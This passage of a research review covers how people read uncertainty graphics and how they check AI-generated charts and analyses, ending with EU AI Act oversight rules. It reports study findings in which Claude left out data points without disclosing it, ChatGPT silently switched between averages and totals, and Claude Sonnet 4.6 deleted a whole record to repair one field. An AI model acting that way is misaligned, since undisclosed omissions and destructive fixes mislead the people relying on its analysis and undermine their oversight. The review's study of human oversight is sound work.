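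The 37 general participants, mostly graduate students, were more confident in their decisions with the black marks (8.70 out of 10) than with the gradual shading (6.83). They also trusted the predictions more with the black marks while deciding. But when rating the formats afterwards, they considered the AI more reliable with the gradual shading. Some said the blurred colours were informative but made it harder to see where one stage ended and the next began.

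Ten experts in neurology, brain imaging or dementia research were also more confident with the black marks, but they trusted the AI more with the gradual shading. After the task, they rated the shading 8.2 for trustworthiness and the black marks 1.8. For every quality they rated, the two formats' averages add up to exactly 10 and have the same standard deviation. That would happen if the experts had divided ten points between the formats, and the ratings would then show which format they preferred but not how much they trusted either.

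Experts who saw the same patient in both formats changed their judgment about a third of the time. Reyes and colleagues did not show any expert the same patient twice in the same format, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The higher confidence with black marks may have been misplaced, as they suspect, but they report no accuracy figures that could confirm this. One expert warned that "Uncertainty is not a proof of validity". Every image showed uncertainty in some form, so the experiment had no comparison without it.

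### Why the results conflict

Marusich and colleagues found that showing a model's uncertainty made people's decisions more accurate, but Zhao and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues found no improvement. One possible reason it doesn't always help is that people can improve on a model only if they have information it lacks. In a yes-or-no task, a calibrated model's answer is always at least 50% likely to be right, because otherwise the model would give the other answer. Low confidence is therefore no reason to overrule the model unless the reviewer's own answer adds some evidence.

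If the reviewer and the model make mistakes independently, and they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h]

where m is the model's probability of being right in that case and h is the reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer is right 70% of the time. If the model is 90% sure, it is right in 79% of such disagreements, and the reviewer should give in. If it is only 60% sure, it is right in 39%, and the reviewer should overrule it. But if the reviewer is guessing, h is 50% and the formula reduces to m, so the model's answer is always at least as good.

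Marusich and colleagues gave people and the model the same information, which probably explains why so few people beat it. Seeing the model's uncertainty could still have helped them recognize when it was nearly sure and they should not overrule it. A nurse who has spoken to a patient, or a loan officer who knows that an employer is about to close, has information the model lacks and could make better use of a low confidence score than the participants could.

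The quality of the scores also varied. Fregosi and colleagues had deliberately reversed the labels in 7 of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, so participants had little reason to rely on them. Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to check their scores, which they admit would be impossible in a working system. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and note that language models are often overconfident even when wrong. An overconfident score will mislead people even if it is displayed accurately and they read it correctly.

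Pay affects how carefully people read the charts. Wu and colleagues suppose that participants in the salting task earn $1 a decision, plus or minus one cent for each point. A rational agent who ignored the display would expect 92.0 cents a decision, and one who read it perfectly would expect 94.3 cents. In the real bus experiment, perfect use of the display was worth less than 30 cents over 40 decisions. In the fantasy-sports game it was worth 51 cents on top of $1.66, a much stronger incentive. Marusich and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5 for 40 decisions. Zhao and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy, but estimates had to be 5 points closer on average to earn another 20 cents. With so little at stake, some participants may have ignored a display they could have used well.

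## Surveys and field studies of forecast graphics

People who look at a hurricane map or an election forecast may have a home to protect or a vote to cast, unlike most participants in these experiments. They usually know who made the chart, and many already have firm expectations about what it will show. In surveys and field studies, researchers can rarely assign charts at random, and there is often no agreed answer about what a person should have done after seeing one.

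### What the hurricane cone shows

For each storm, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that widens along the forecast path. To make the cone, the agency draws a circle around the forecast position of the storm's centre at each of several times, then encloses all the circles in one outline (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles (72 km) one day ahead, 95 nautical miles (176 km) three days ahead and 200 nautical miles (370 km) five days ahead.

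Every Atlantic storm in a season gets circles of the same size. The cone therefore shows how accurate past forecasts were, and its width does not depend on the storm's size or strength. Dangerous winds can extend far outside the cone, and the storm's centre should fall outside any given circle a third of the time.

The two-thirds figure is also not the chance that a particular town will be hit. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) gives places inside the cone a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre. That can't be right, because the five-day circle is 740 km across and the centre will cross only a narrow strip of it. Lay readers probably make the same mistake, since even researchers who study the cone can make it.

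### How residents read it

Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019 for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*. The residents looked at a cone graphic and marked statements about it as true or false. All the statements in the table are false.

| Statement | Share who thought it was true |
|---|---|
| The graphic shows the size of the storm | 44% |
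| The graphic shows areas where damage will occur | 40% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The dotted part shows areas that will have heavy rain | 46% |

The dotted part covered days four and five of the forecast. Only 18% of the residents answered all five questions about the whole graphic correctly.

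People who guess at true-or-false questions are wrong half the time, so an error rate of 48% could mean that nearly half of Floridians believe the cone's edge is a boundary of danger, or that most didn't know and guessed. Some may also have answered carelessly, since 29% said they would be "least worried" by a hurricane warning, and more people were "most worried" by the symbol for a tropical depression, the weakest type of storm, than by the one for a major hurricane. The dotted area is the clearest case of a real misreading, because people did worse than they would have by guessing.

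### Hurricane Charley

Such misreadings may have affected how people responded to Hurricane Charley in August 2004. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how the thin black line marking the forecast path in the middle of the cone pointed at Tampa Bay for more than a day as the storm approached. At 2 p.m. on 13 August, the forecasters moved the line south to Charlotte County. Less than two hours later, the storm came ashore there with winds of 145 miles an hour. Many residents had not left, although the county had been inside the cone for four days.

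In a government survey after Hurricane Charley, 53% of people in the most flood-prone zones around Tampa Bay said they had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar zones on the south-west coast, which includes Charlotte County. About half of those who stayed on the south-west coast said they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit their location directly. This fits the idea that people watched the forecast track line and ignored the cone around it. But Broad and colleagues do not claim that the graphic caused anyone to stay, since evacuation also depends on official orders, housing, transport and pets.

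The government then invited comments on three designs. Of 962 people who replied, 540 preferred the existing one, 201 preferred a row of coloured circles, and 121 preferred a cone with dots but no line. Some thought the alternatives showed a bigger cone, although the cone was the same size in all three. One person who saw the dots without the line wrote that they had "mentally connected the dots". The vote is weak evidence about which design people understood best, because those who replied were mostly people interested enough to visit the agency's website, and many liked what they were used to.

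### Many tracks instead of a cone

Forecasters could draw many possible tracks instead of a cone. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr compared the two displays in an experiment with 179 students. Each map of the Gulf Coast showed an oil rig and gave the hurricane's current size or strength. The students had to assume that the hurricane would reach the rig, and then choose its size or strength on arrival. Neither display gave any information about future size, but the researchers found that people could mistake the widening cone for a growing storm.

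In an earlier experiment by the same group, people estimated the damage at a rig. They expected more damage at later points along the path when they saw any of three versions of the cone, but less when they saw separate tracks. Expecting less makes more sense, because the tracks spread out over time and any one place becomes less likely to be hit.

The Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia* describes a different error, which arises when forecasts show separate tracks. When people chose which of two rigs would suffer more damage, they mostly picked the one nearer the centre of the forecast, but they did so less often if the other rig lay exactly on a drawn track. Each track is one of many that the forecasters could have drawn, so a rig on a track is in no more danger than one just beside it.

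### Changes to the cone up to 2026

When the cone first appeared in 2002, its circles were based on the average error over the previous ten years. The National Hurricane Center adopted the two-thirds rule in 2007. Rhome (2026), in *Service Change Notice 26-27*, announced two visible changes from about 15 May 2026. The map used to colour only the coast, but it now also colours inland areas under a watch (dangerous winds are possible) or a warning (they are expected). The whole cone is now plain white, without the dotted area that confused most of the Florida residents.

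Researchers at Florida State University tested the inland colours with people in Florida and Georgia, using maps of Hurricane Ian from 2022. According to the university's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (2026), people who saw the new map were better at finding areas under a watch, but no better at finding areas under a warning. They didn't think the risk was higher or plan to do more to protect themselves. Ian was over, so they had no real decision to make, and people with a storm approaching might respond differently.

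Better forecasts create another problem because they shrink the cone. Most of the Atlantic circles that form it shrank by 4–8% in 2026 because recent forecast errors were smaller. The storms are no smaller, but people who treat the cone's edge as a boundary may think a town now just outside it is safer.

The National Hurricane Center also tested a different cone during the 2026 season and took public comments on it until 30 November. The new cone replaces the circles with ellipses, which separate errors in the storm's speed from errors in its direction. Each ellipse should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent and normally distributed, and each axis covered 90% of its own errors, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time, so the axes have to be longer. A 90% cone is a better guide to where the centre will go, but wind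 and flooding can still extend beyond its edge. Where it is wider than the old cone, some people will probably think the storm is bigger.

### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecaster can turn the same polls into an expected share of the vote or a probability of winning:

probability of winning = 1 − Φ((50 − expected share) / standard deviation)

Here Φ is the function used for the boulder game. With a standard deviation of a little over 4 points, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has an 87% chance of winning, which sounds much more decisive than a 55% vote share.

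In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 members of a US survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected vote share, some saw the candidate's probability of winning, and some saw both. The table shows their average answers when the candidate was well ahead.

| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people estimated |
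|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a candidate's probability of winning expected a landslide and were more certain who would win than people who saw the projected vote share. Of those who saw only the probability, 8.6% gave roughly that number as the vote share. Westwood and colleagues conclude that probability forecasts confuse people, but the vote share also misled people. Those who saw it underestimated the candidate's chance of winning by 27 points, compared with 17 for those who saw the probability, so some of the probability group's extra certainty was justified.

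Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, which made no difference to their answers. By the researchers' formulas, this margin covered only the uncertainty about the average of 20 simulated surveys, while the probability of winning reflected how much single surveys differed. Someone who thought the margin covered all the uncertainty should have concluded that a candidate with a forecast vote share of 55% was almost sure to win. The researchers thus mixed up the same two kinds of uncertainty as the boulder players did, which made the two forecasts less equivalent than they intended.

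To study turnout, the researchers had 1,171 people play a game of five elections, each starting with $15 and belonging to a team. Voting cost $1 and slightly raised the team's chances, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a probability of winning, both chosen at random. When the probability was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect, but its estimated effect per point was nearly as large as that of the probability (0.13 compared with 0.17). The vote share estimate was much less precise because vote shares never went more than 10 points from even. Probabilities may discourage voters mainly because they move much further from 50 than vote shares do.

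Published forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts could have been an important factor in her defeat. Their voting game is weak evidence for this because it had no campaigns, civic duty or queues, and players voted five times within minutes. They also found no evidence that a likely win discouraged players more than a likely defeat. If the same is true of real voters, forecasts discourage supporters of both candidates from voting, and change the result only if one candidate's supporters see them more often or react more strongly.

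The researchers believe Clinton's supporters did see the forecasts more often, because the websites that published them had left-leaning audiences. In national survey data, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but this is only a correlation, and the question doesn't mention forecasts. In the panel study, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues cite a stronger real-world result from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls from the mainland had come out. But an exit poll leaves little doubt about who won, unlike a forecast of 70%. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, a reply to the best-known forecasting website, the team acknowledged that its work can't definitively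 show whether forecasts were decisive in 2016.

Forecasts may also influence people with money at risk. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because of an error in how it handled partial results. The Republicans' odds on a betting market then rose above 50%, and government bond yields rose slightly. Traders may have relied on the faulty forecast, although they could also have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the early results.

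### The Bank of England's fan charts

From 1996 the Bank of England drew its inflation forecast as a fan, with shaded bands that widened into the future. For each quarter, the Bank's policy committee judged the most likely rate of inflation, how uncertain it was and whether the risks were greater above or below it. To estimate the uncertainty, the committee started from the size of past forecast errors, which are also the basis for the hurricane cone, but it could widen or narrow the fan when it thought the times were unusual.

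The Bank turned these judgments into a distribution by joining halves of two normal curves at the most likely value. If the lower half has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the upper half 1.5, the chance that inflation will be above the most likely value is 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%. In later versions of the chart, the darkest band covered 30% of the probability and the whole fan 90%, so one outcome in ten should lie outside it. In 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, far above the fans the Bank had drawn a year earlier.

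Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to drop the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't explain more directly, and drew little public attention. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios, which show how inflation and interest rates would change if, for example, wages rose faster than expected. The Bank promised to act on his recommendations. Its November 2024 report discussed three cases for how long high inflation might persist, and its May 2025 report included two scenarios.

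The review did not test whether readers understood the fan charts, so it offers little evidence about how to draw uncertainty. Scenarios explain why a forecast might be wrong, which a fan chart can't do. But they usually come without probabilities, and readers may give one scenario too much weight, as people did with single hurricane tracks.

### Age and education

Forecasters who publish charts for the public also need to know how many people can read an ordinary chart. Rice, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics*, tested 3,176 US adults from a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits to represent the population. Each person saw a chart of older Americans' living arrangements, which was either a line chart or one of two kinds of stacked bar chart. They chose which of five statements the chart supported, then estimated four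 values.

People with more education did better on both tasks, and people over 45 did worse than those under 30. After allowing for income and other differences, the odds of an estimate being within 5 points were about 31% higher for people with postgraduate education than for those who hadn't finished high school, and about 21% lower for people over 60 than for those under 30. These gaps are modest, at most 7 percentage points on any one question. The paper's text says that age made no significant difference to the statements once education was taken into account, but its table shows a significant difference.

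Many people hardly tried on the statements. On these, 686 people spent less than five seconds per item, compared with 141 on the easier estimates, even though the statements came first. Rushing was more common among people with less education and lower incomes, which may be a sign of frustration. These charts showed survey results with no uncertainty, so more people would probably give up on a chart of a model's predictions.

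The Florida survey found nearly the opposite pattern, with scores on the cone rising with age and falling with education on some questions. The survey had a much less representative sample, with 60% of respondents under 35, and looked at each characteristic separately. It also tested knowledge of one graphic, and older Floridians have lived through more hurricane seasons. Education may help people read an unfamiliar chart even if it doesn't teach them what the edge of the cone means.

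### COVID-19 charts in British newspapers

In *From content to context*, Tong (2023) interviewed 18 people in the UK about 11 charts and maps that newspapers had published during the pandemic. Participants rated the trustworthiness of each graphic from 0 to 5 and explained why. Most ratings were 3 or higher. The graphics included line graphs, bar graphs, maps and a scatter plot, but no participant gave the type of chart as a reason for trusting or distrusting it.

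People talked about where the data came from, which newspaper had printed the chart, and whether it matched what they had seen or heard. About a third gave low ratings to two charts based on surveys by polling companies they didn't know. Several distrusted a chart because it was in the *Daily Mail*, while one trusted a chart with no source because the *Financial Times* had published it. A link to the data reassured even people who never used it. "I don't download that data and look at it," one software engineer said, but he still thought the link was important.

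This seems to contradict the experiments in which people trusted sina plots more than bar charts, or chose dotplots over intervals, but those researchers kept the data and the source the same, so the format was the main thing left to judge. Tong's charts differed in topic, source and newspaper, and with 18 people a moderate effect of format could easily go unnoticed. People may also respond to a format without being aware of it. Tong's participants did notice mistakes in the charts. One complained that bars for 41.3 and 14.1 were the same length, and another distrusted a graph because of a spelling mistake.

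The interviewees were mostly well-educated professionals, and they saw the charts without the articles, which may have made them think harder about sources. Those who worked with data were the most sceptical about how it had been collected. Still, the interviews suggest that a format that raises trust by half a standard deviation in an experiment may matter much less when readers already have an opinion of the publisher. A reviewer who knows which department or supplier built a model could likewise judge its charts by the builder's reputation before reading the values.

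## Interviews and observation of people checking AI-made analyses

Tong's participants judged charts that journalists had chosen and published. A person can now upload a spreadsheet to an AI system and ask a question in plain English, and the system chooses the data, does the calculation and returns a chart with a written conclusion. If a manager at the meal company asks which district brings in the most money, the system may have to combine two tables, leave out cancelled orders and add up the rest before drawing the chart. A mistake in any of these steps may not be visible in the chart.

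Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, examined 700 public claims and charts and sorted the problems by where they arose, such as in the data, the analysis, the drawing or the text. They use the existing term "visualization mirage" for a chart that looks credible until someone examines the data or analysis behind it. They deliberately collected doubtful material, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common mirages are.

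### Novices using ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people aged 18 to 30 using ChatGPT to explore data on films or cars. None had training or professional experience in data science, visualisation or graphic design, and 14 were students. Each did three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres usually perform better, and wrote down three to five findings for each. Three of the researchers then examined all 178 charts from the 60 sessions.

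They judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 hard to use, mostly because of coding errors, severe clutter, or poor choices of axes and colours. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that didn't suit the data, such as scientific notation for money (68), and cropped axes (50). ChatGPT did not flag any of the 42 worst charts as a problem, although it suggested optional improvements to 30 of them.

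Participants wrote down 11 factually wrong findings, roughly 4% to 6% of the total. They copied none of these from ChatGPT, and ten came from charts with serious design problems, so participants probably misread the charts. But a person can read a chart correctly and still be misled by the calculation behind it.

This could easily have happened to two participants, P11 and P16, who both asked ChatGPT how film budgets and takings had changed over the years. Each got a line chart, and the two looked almost the same except that their trends were opposite. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one session and added them up in the other, without disclosing this choice. Suppose a dataset has 10 films from one year with an average budget of $50 million, and 30 from a later year with an average of $30 million. The average falls from $50 million to $30 million while the total rises from $500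 million to $900 million. Both lines would be correct, but an investor choosing a single film needs the average, since the total might rise only because the dataset contains more films from recent years.

P11 said of ChatGPT, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs," and added that explanations of its choices would help. Yet neither P11 nor P16 tried to verify the data, although they might have resolved the issue by asking whether the line showed an average or a total.

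Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify data across 60 sessions. These were mostly questions about formulas or how ChatGPT had combined the values. Participants rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5 and their intention to verify it at 2.93. Eight linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Participants usually reacted only when something looked wrong, and 11 of their 16 attempts to remove clutter failed.

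If people check only when a chart looks wrong, they will check less as AI systems get better at drawing, whether or not the analysis also improves. When the researchers gave the same opening requests to Gemini and Claude, Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 flaws and Claude's 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's, and neither model produced an unusable chart. But Claude often left out data points without disclosing it. Newer models probably draw better charts than these.

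The novices had no stake in the results, and nobody had told them to look for mistakes. People may be more careful in their own affairs, or at least believe they are. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found that many reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. That works for public facts, but a manager can't find the company's delivery records in other online sources.

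### A faithful drawing of a wrong total

Suppose the meal company keeps order values in one table and delivery records in another. Cancelled orders have no delivery record, so the AI system leaves them out by joining the tables, which matches each order with every delivery record that has the same order number. Drivers in the North district record both pickup and delivery, while those in the South record only delivery. Each northern order therefore appears twice in the joined table, and the system adds its value twice.

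| Order | District | Value | Delivery records | Amount added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | North | $20 | 2 | $40 |
| 102 | North | $30 | 2 | $60 |
| 103 | South | $40 | 1 | $40 |
| 104 | South | $35 | 1 | $35 |

The true totals are $50 for the North and $75 for the South, but the chart shows $100 and $75. Its bars are the right height for those numbers, its axis starts at zero, and its labels are correct. The manager could check every feature of the drawing and still conclude that the North earns more.

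Some checks of the numbers would also miss the mistake. The average northern order is still $25, because counting every order twice doesn't change the average. A confidence interval for that average would look more precise. With many orders, it would be about 29% narrower, because duplication doubles n but barely changes the standard deviation, so the standard error shrinks by a factor of √2. The manager could find the mistake by noticing that four orders had become six rows, or that the chart's total of $175 didn't match the $125 in the accounts.

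Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, point out that most visualisation software treats its input as a single table, and that hiding the joins that produced the table causes subtle errors. Faults in the original data can cause similar errors. For example, if a district's name is spelled two ways, its sales may be split between two bars.

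The manager could ask an AI system to look for such faults, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, planted five faults in 100 records of emergency calls and tested four models. All four noticed a missing value. Two columns gave conflicting times for one call, and only GPT-5 both found and repaired this without a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to repair a corrupted postcode by deleting the whole row, which would have removed a real call from any later chart. The researchers planted only one example of each fault, and newer models may do better.

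*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a comparison in which AI reviewers found faults that human reviewers had not raised. In one case, an analyst had run a method on simulated data instead of the real data. Finding such faults often required reading and running the code, which a person who sees only the finished chart can't do.

Even an analysis without mistakes may depend on choices that the chart doesn't show. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training examined 40 of these analyses, with three reviewers assigned to each. For 31 of the analyses, at least two of the three found no major methodological error. A reviewer who looks only for errors could therefore approve either conclusion without learning that another reasonable analysis supports the opposite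 one.

### How analysts check

People who work with data know more about what can go wrong. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed 22 professionals at a large software company checking an AI assistant's answers to questions about real datasets. Thirteen of them were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. The screen showed the assistant's explanation, its code, the original data and its intermediate tables, with small charts summarising each column. The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

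In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts began by following the assistant's steps. They often turned to the data once they suspected a problem, and used the code about as often as the written explanation. Several liked the small charts for a quick look at the data, but three distrusted the charts because they didn't know how the software had made them. The tasks mainly involved filtering, combining and counting data, so we can learn little from the study about how analysts would inspect a finished chart.

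Some participants caught errors with ordinary knowledge. One noticed that the assistant had left "Nivea Men" out of a list of Nivea products, and another noticed that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film. In a task about air travel, the assistant had counted each booking row as a separate flight, an error much like the duplicated orders. One analyst thought 2,800 flights "felt like a lot" and investigated. Another was sceptical at first, but compared the assistant's explanation and code with the data and decided that the result "looked more or less correct".

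Another analyst went through the original data by hand but relied on the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The assistant had counted all the items returned instead of counting each different product once, and the analyst approved its answer. Both analysts did a lot of checking, but they let the assistant's reasoning shape what they expected to find.

One participant quickly calculated how many rows a merged table should have and compared that with the actual number. This check would expose the meal company's duplicated orders. In the participant's case, the numbers seemed not to match, although the analysis was correct. Merging tables can correctly add rows, such as when a film has several actors, so an unexpected row count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the analysis is wrong.

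The analysts checked far more than the novices, but training may not be the main reason. Gu and colleagues asked the analysts to find out whether the answer was wrong, started them on a practice task that contained an error, and showed them the intermediate tables. Lee and colleagues asked the novices for findings, and ChatGPT often did not show its calculations.

The kind of check also matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising an AI coding agent on tasks with hidden faults. One task was to calculate a running total from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Participants tested risks specific to the task in 40 of 71 cases. A general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its code, would not necessarily have exposed the fault in the billing task, just as rerunning the meal company's analysis would only give $100 again.

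### More charts than people can check

Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, interviewed 16 experts in 14 countries who build, study or advise on dashboards (screens that combine several charts). All used language models. Seven said AI-made charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One recalled a mock-up in which the AI had typed in an incorrect key figure, and also recalled a chart that looked correct but had the months sorted alphabetically.

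Six experts noted that AI tools produce so many alternatives that checking them becomes laborious. If an AI system makes 20 charts in a few minutes and each takes 15 minutes to check, the reviewer has five hours of work. One expert feared a "death of a thousand dashboards", with too many for anyone to use. Others said that AI had improved their work without making it faster. Some of the experts build or sell dashboard products, which may affect their view of the future but gives them little reason to exaggerate how hard checking is.

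### Counting the errors that people miss

Interviews can show what makes people suspicious of a chart, but they can't give a detection rate, the proportion of detectable errors that people found, because interviewees don't know how many errors went unnoticed. The expert who remembered the incorrect key figure could describe it only because somebody had noticed it.

Observation comes closer to measuring how often people catch errors when researchers know where the errors are, as Gu and colleagues did. Their participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks (65%), but this isn't an error detection rate, because 13 of the analyses were correct and some suspicions were unfounded. Different people also checked different tasks. The trend-line experiments could measure how often people accepted a wrong model because the researchers controlled the size of the error and showed each person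 many lines.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 10 marketing and sales professionals, then another 18, to see who noticed each flaw in eight AI-made analyses of marketing data. Participants read a description of each method and its results but did not see the code. The researchers warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and offered a $6 bonus to the three who did best. Even so, participants in the first survey did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and each of them missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

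In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the 10 people in the first survey noticed. In the second survey, 8 of 9 noticed when the description set out the steps separately, but only 4 of 9 did when it also listed alternatives for each step. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

People were better at noticing a faulty step than a missing one. Most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing and needed no technical knowledge to see it. They would probably have trouble with the duplicated orders too, because "combined the order and delivery tables" sounds like a reasonable step. Reviewers who have not been warned may do worse than these participants, but people who know their own data well may do better.

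### Tracing a number to its source

One of the dashboard experts wanted charts to show where an AI-generated answer came from and let people question it. Dhanoa and colleagues suggest linking each displayed value to its source data, filters and calculation. Such a link could show that the system got $100 for the North's bar by joining the order and delivery tables and adding up four rows. A manager who knew that the North had only two orders could then see the mistake without reading any code.

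Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a system that links a chatbot's claims about website visits to the analysis behind them. In their example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users add an item to their basket but leave before checkout. When the reader points at the number, a panel shows that the system selected mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these two figures, so it is a share of all the selected visitors. About 47% of those who added an item left before checkout, which a shop owner might find much more worrying.

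In the first experiment, 90 people with data-related jobs rated ten correct statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code, and 2.55 with the traced steps. Of the 30 people who saw the code, 17 had little or no programming experience, and the group did not report understanding the system significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Code that many of them probably couldn't follow raised belief in the statements almost as much as steps they could read, and that belief was justified only because all the statements were correct.

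The second experiment, with 90 new people, included four false statements. One gave email's share of website traffic among people aged 45 to 70, but the figure covered everyone because the calculation left out the age filter. People who saw the traced steps rated the false statements as less accurate than the other two groups did. But the system had already marked each false statement and its faulty step in red. So the experiment shows that people heed a correct warning, but it didn't test whether they would have found the missing filter themselves.

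It also matters whether people can see the source itself or only an AI's account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against documents. People worked faster with either relevant passages from the document or explanations written by a language model, but with the explanations they relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. Law and colleagues' panel avoids part of this problem because it shows the steps the software recorded during the calculation. However, this record can't include steps the system omitted, and missing steps are what Virk and Liu's participants most often overlooked.

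## Designing human review of automated analyses

The people in these studies could mostly decide how carefully to check. For some uses of AI, EU law will soon require a person to oversee the system.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must enable the people who oversee it to:

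- understand what it can and can't do, well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt.

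These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Operators of systems already on the market by then have to comply only if the design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

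Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A loan officer could know about automation bias and still approve every recommendation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

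### Whether people can do it

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies assume abilities people lack. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined from around the world, some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means the person must also understand the algorithm and weigh other information.

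Green concludes that people can't reliably do any of this. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies also tend to adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes, which may be harder than making the predictions themselves.

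Green also objects that ineffective oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe and leaves junior staff to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because facial recognition software had misidentified him, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

This evidence shows how people performed with the tools and procedures they had. How much better they could do with improved ones is, in Green's words, "an open empirical question". Green cites one encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

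Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight often fails but treat oversight as something an organisation can design. Overseers need to see evidence of the fault on their screen, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and time to act. A designer can examine each condition separately. Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control, but didn't measure whether overseers caught more errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on oversight as mixed, with inconsistent benefits from training and confidence scores.

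### A review procedure

The experiments on charts and advice suggest a seven-step procedure, though nobody appears to have tested all seven steps together. The table shows which steps researchers have tested with people judging a model or an analysis, and which are extrapolated from other tasks.

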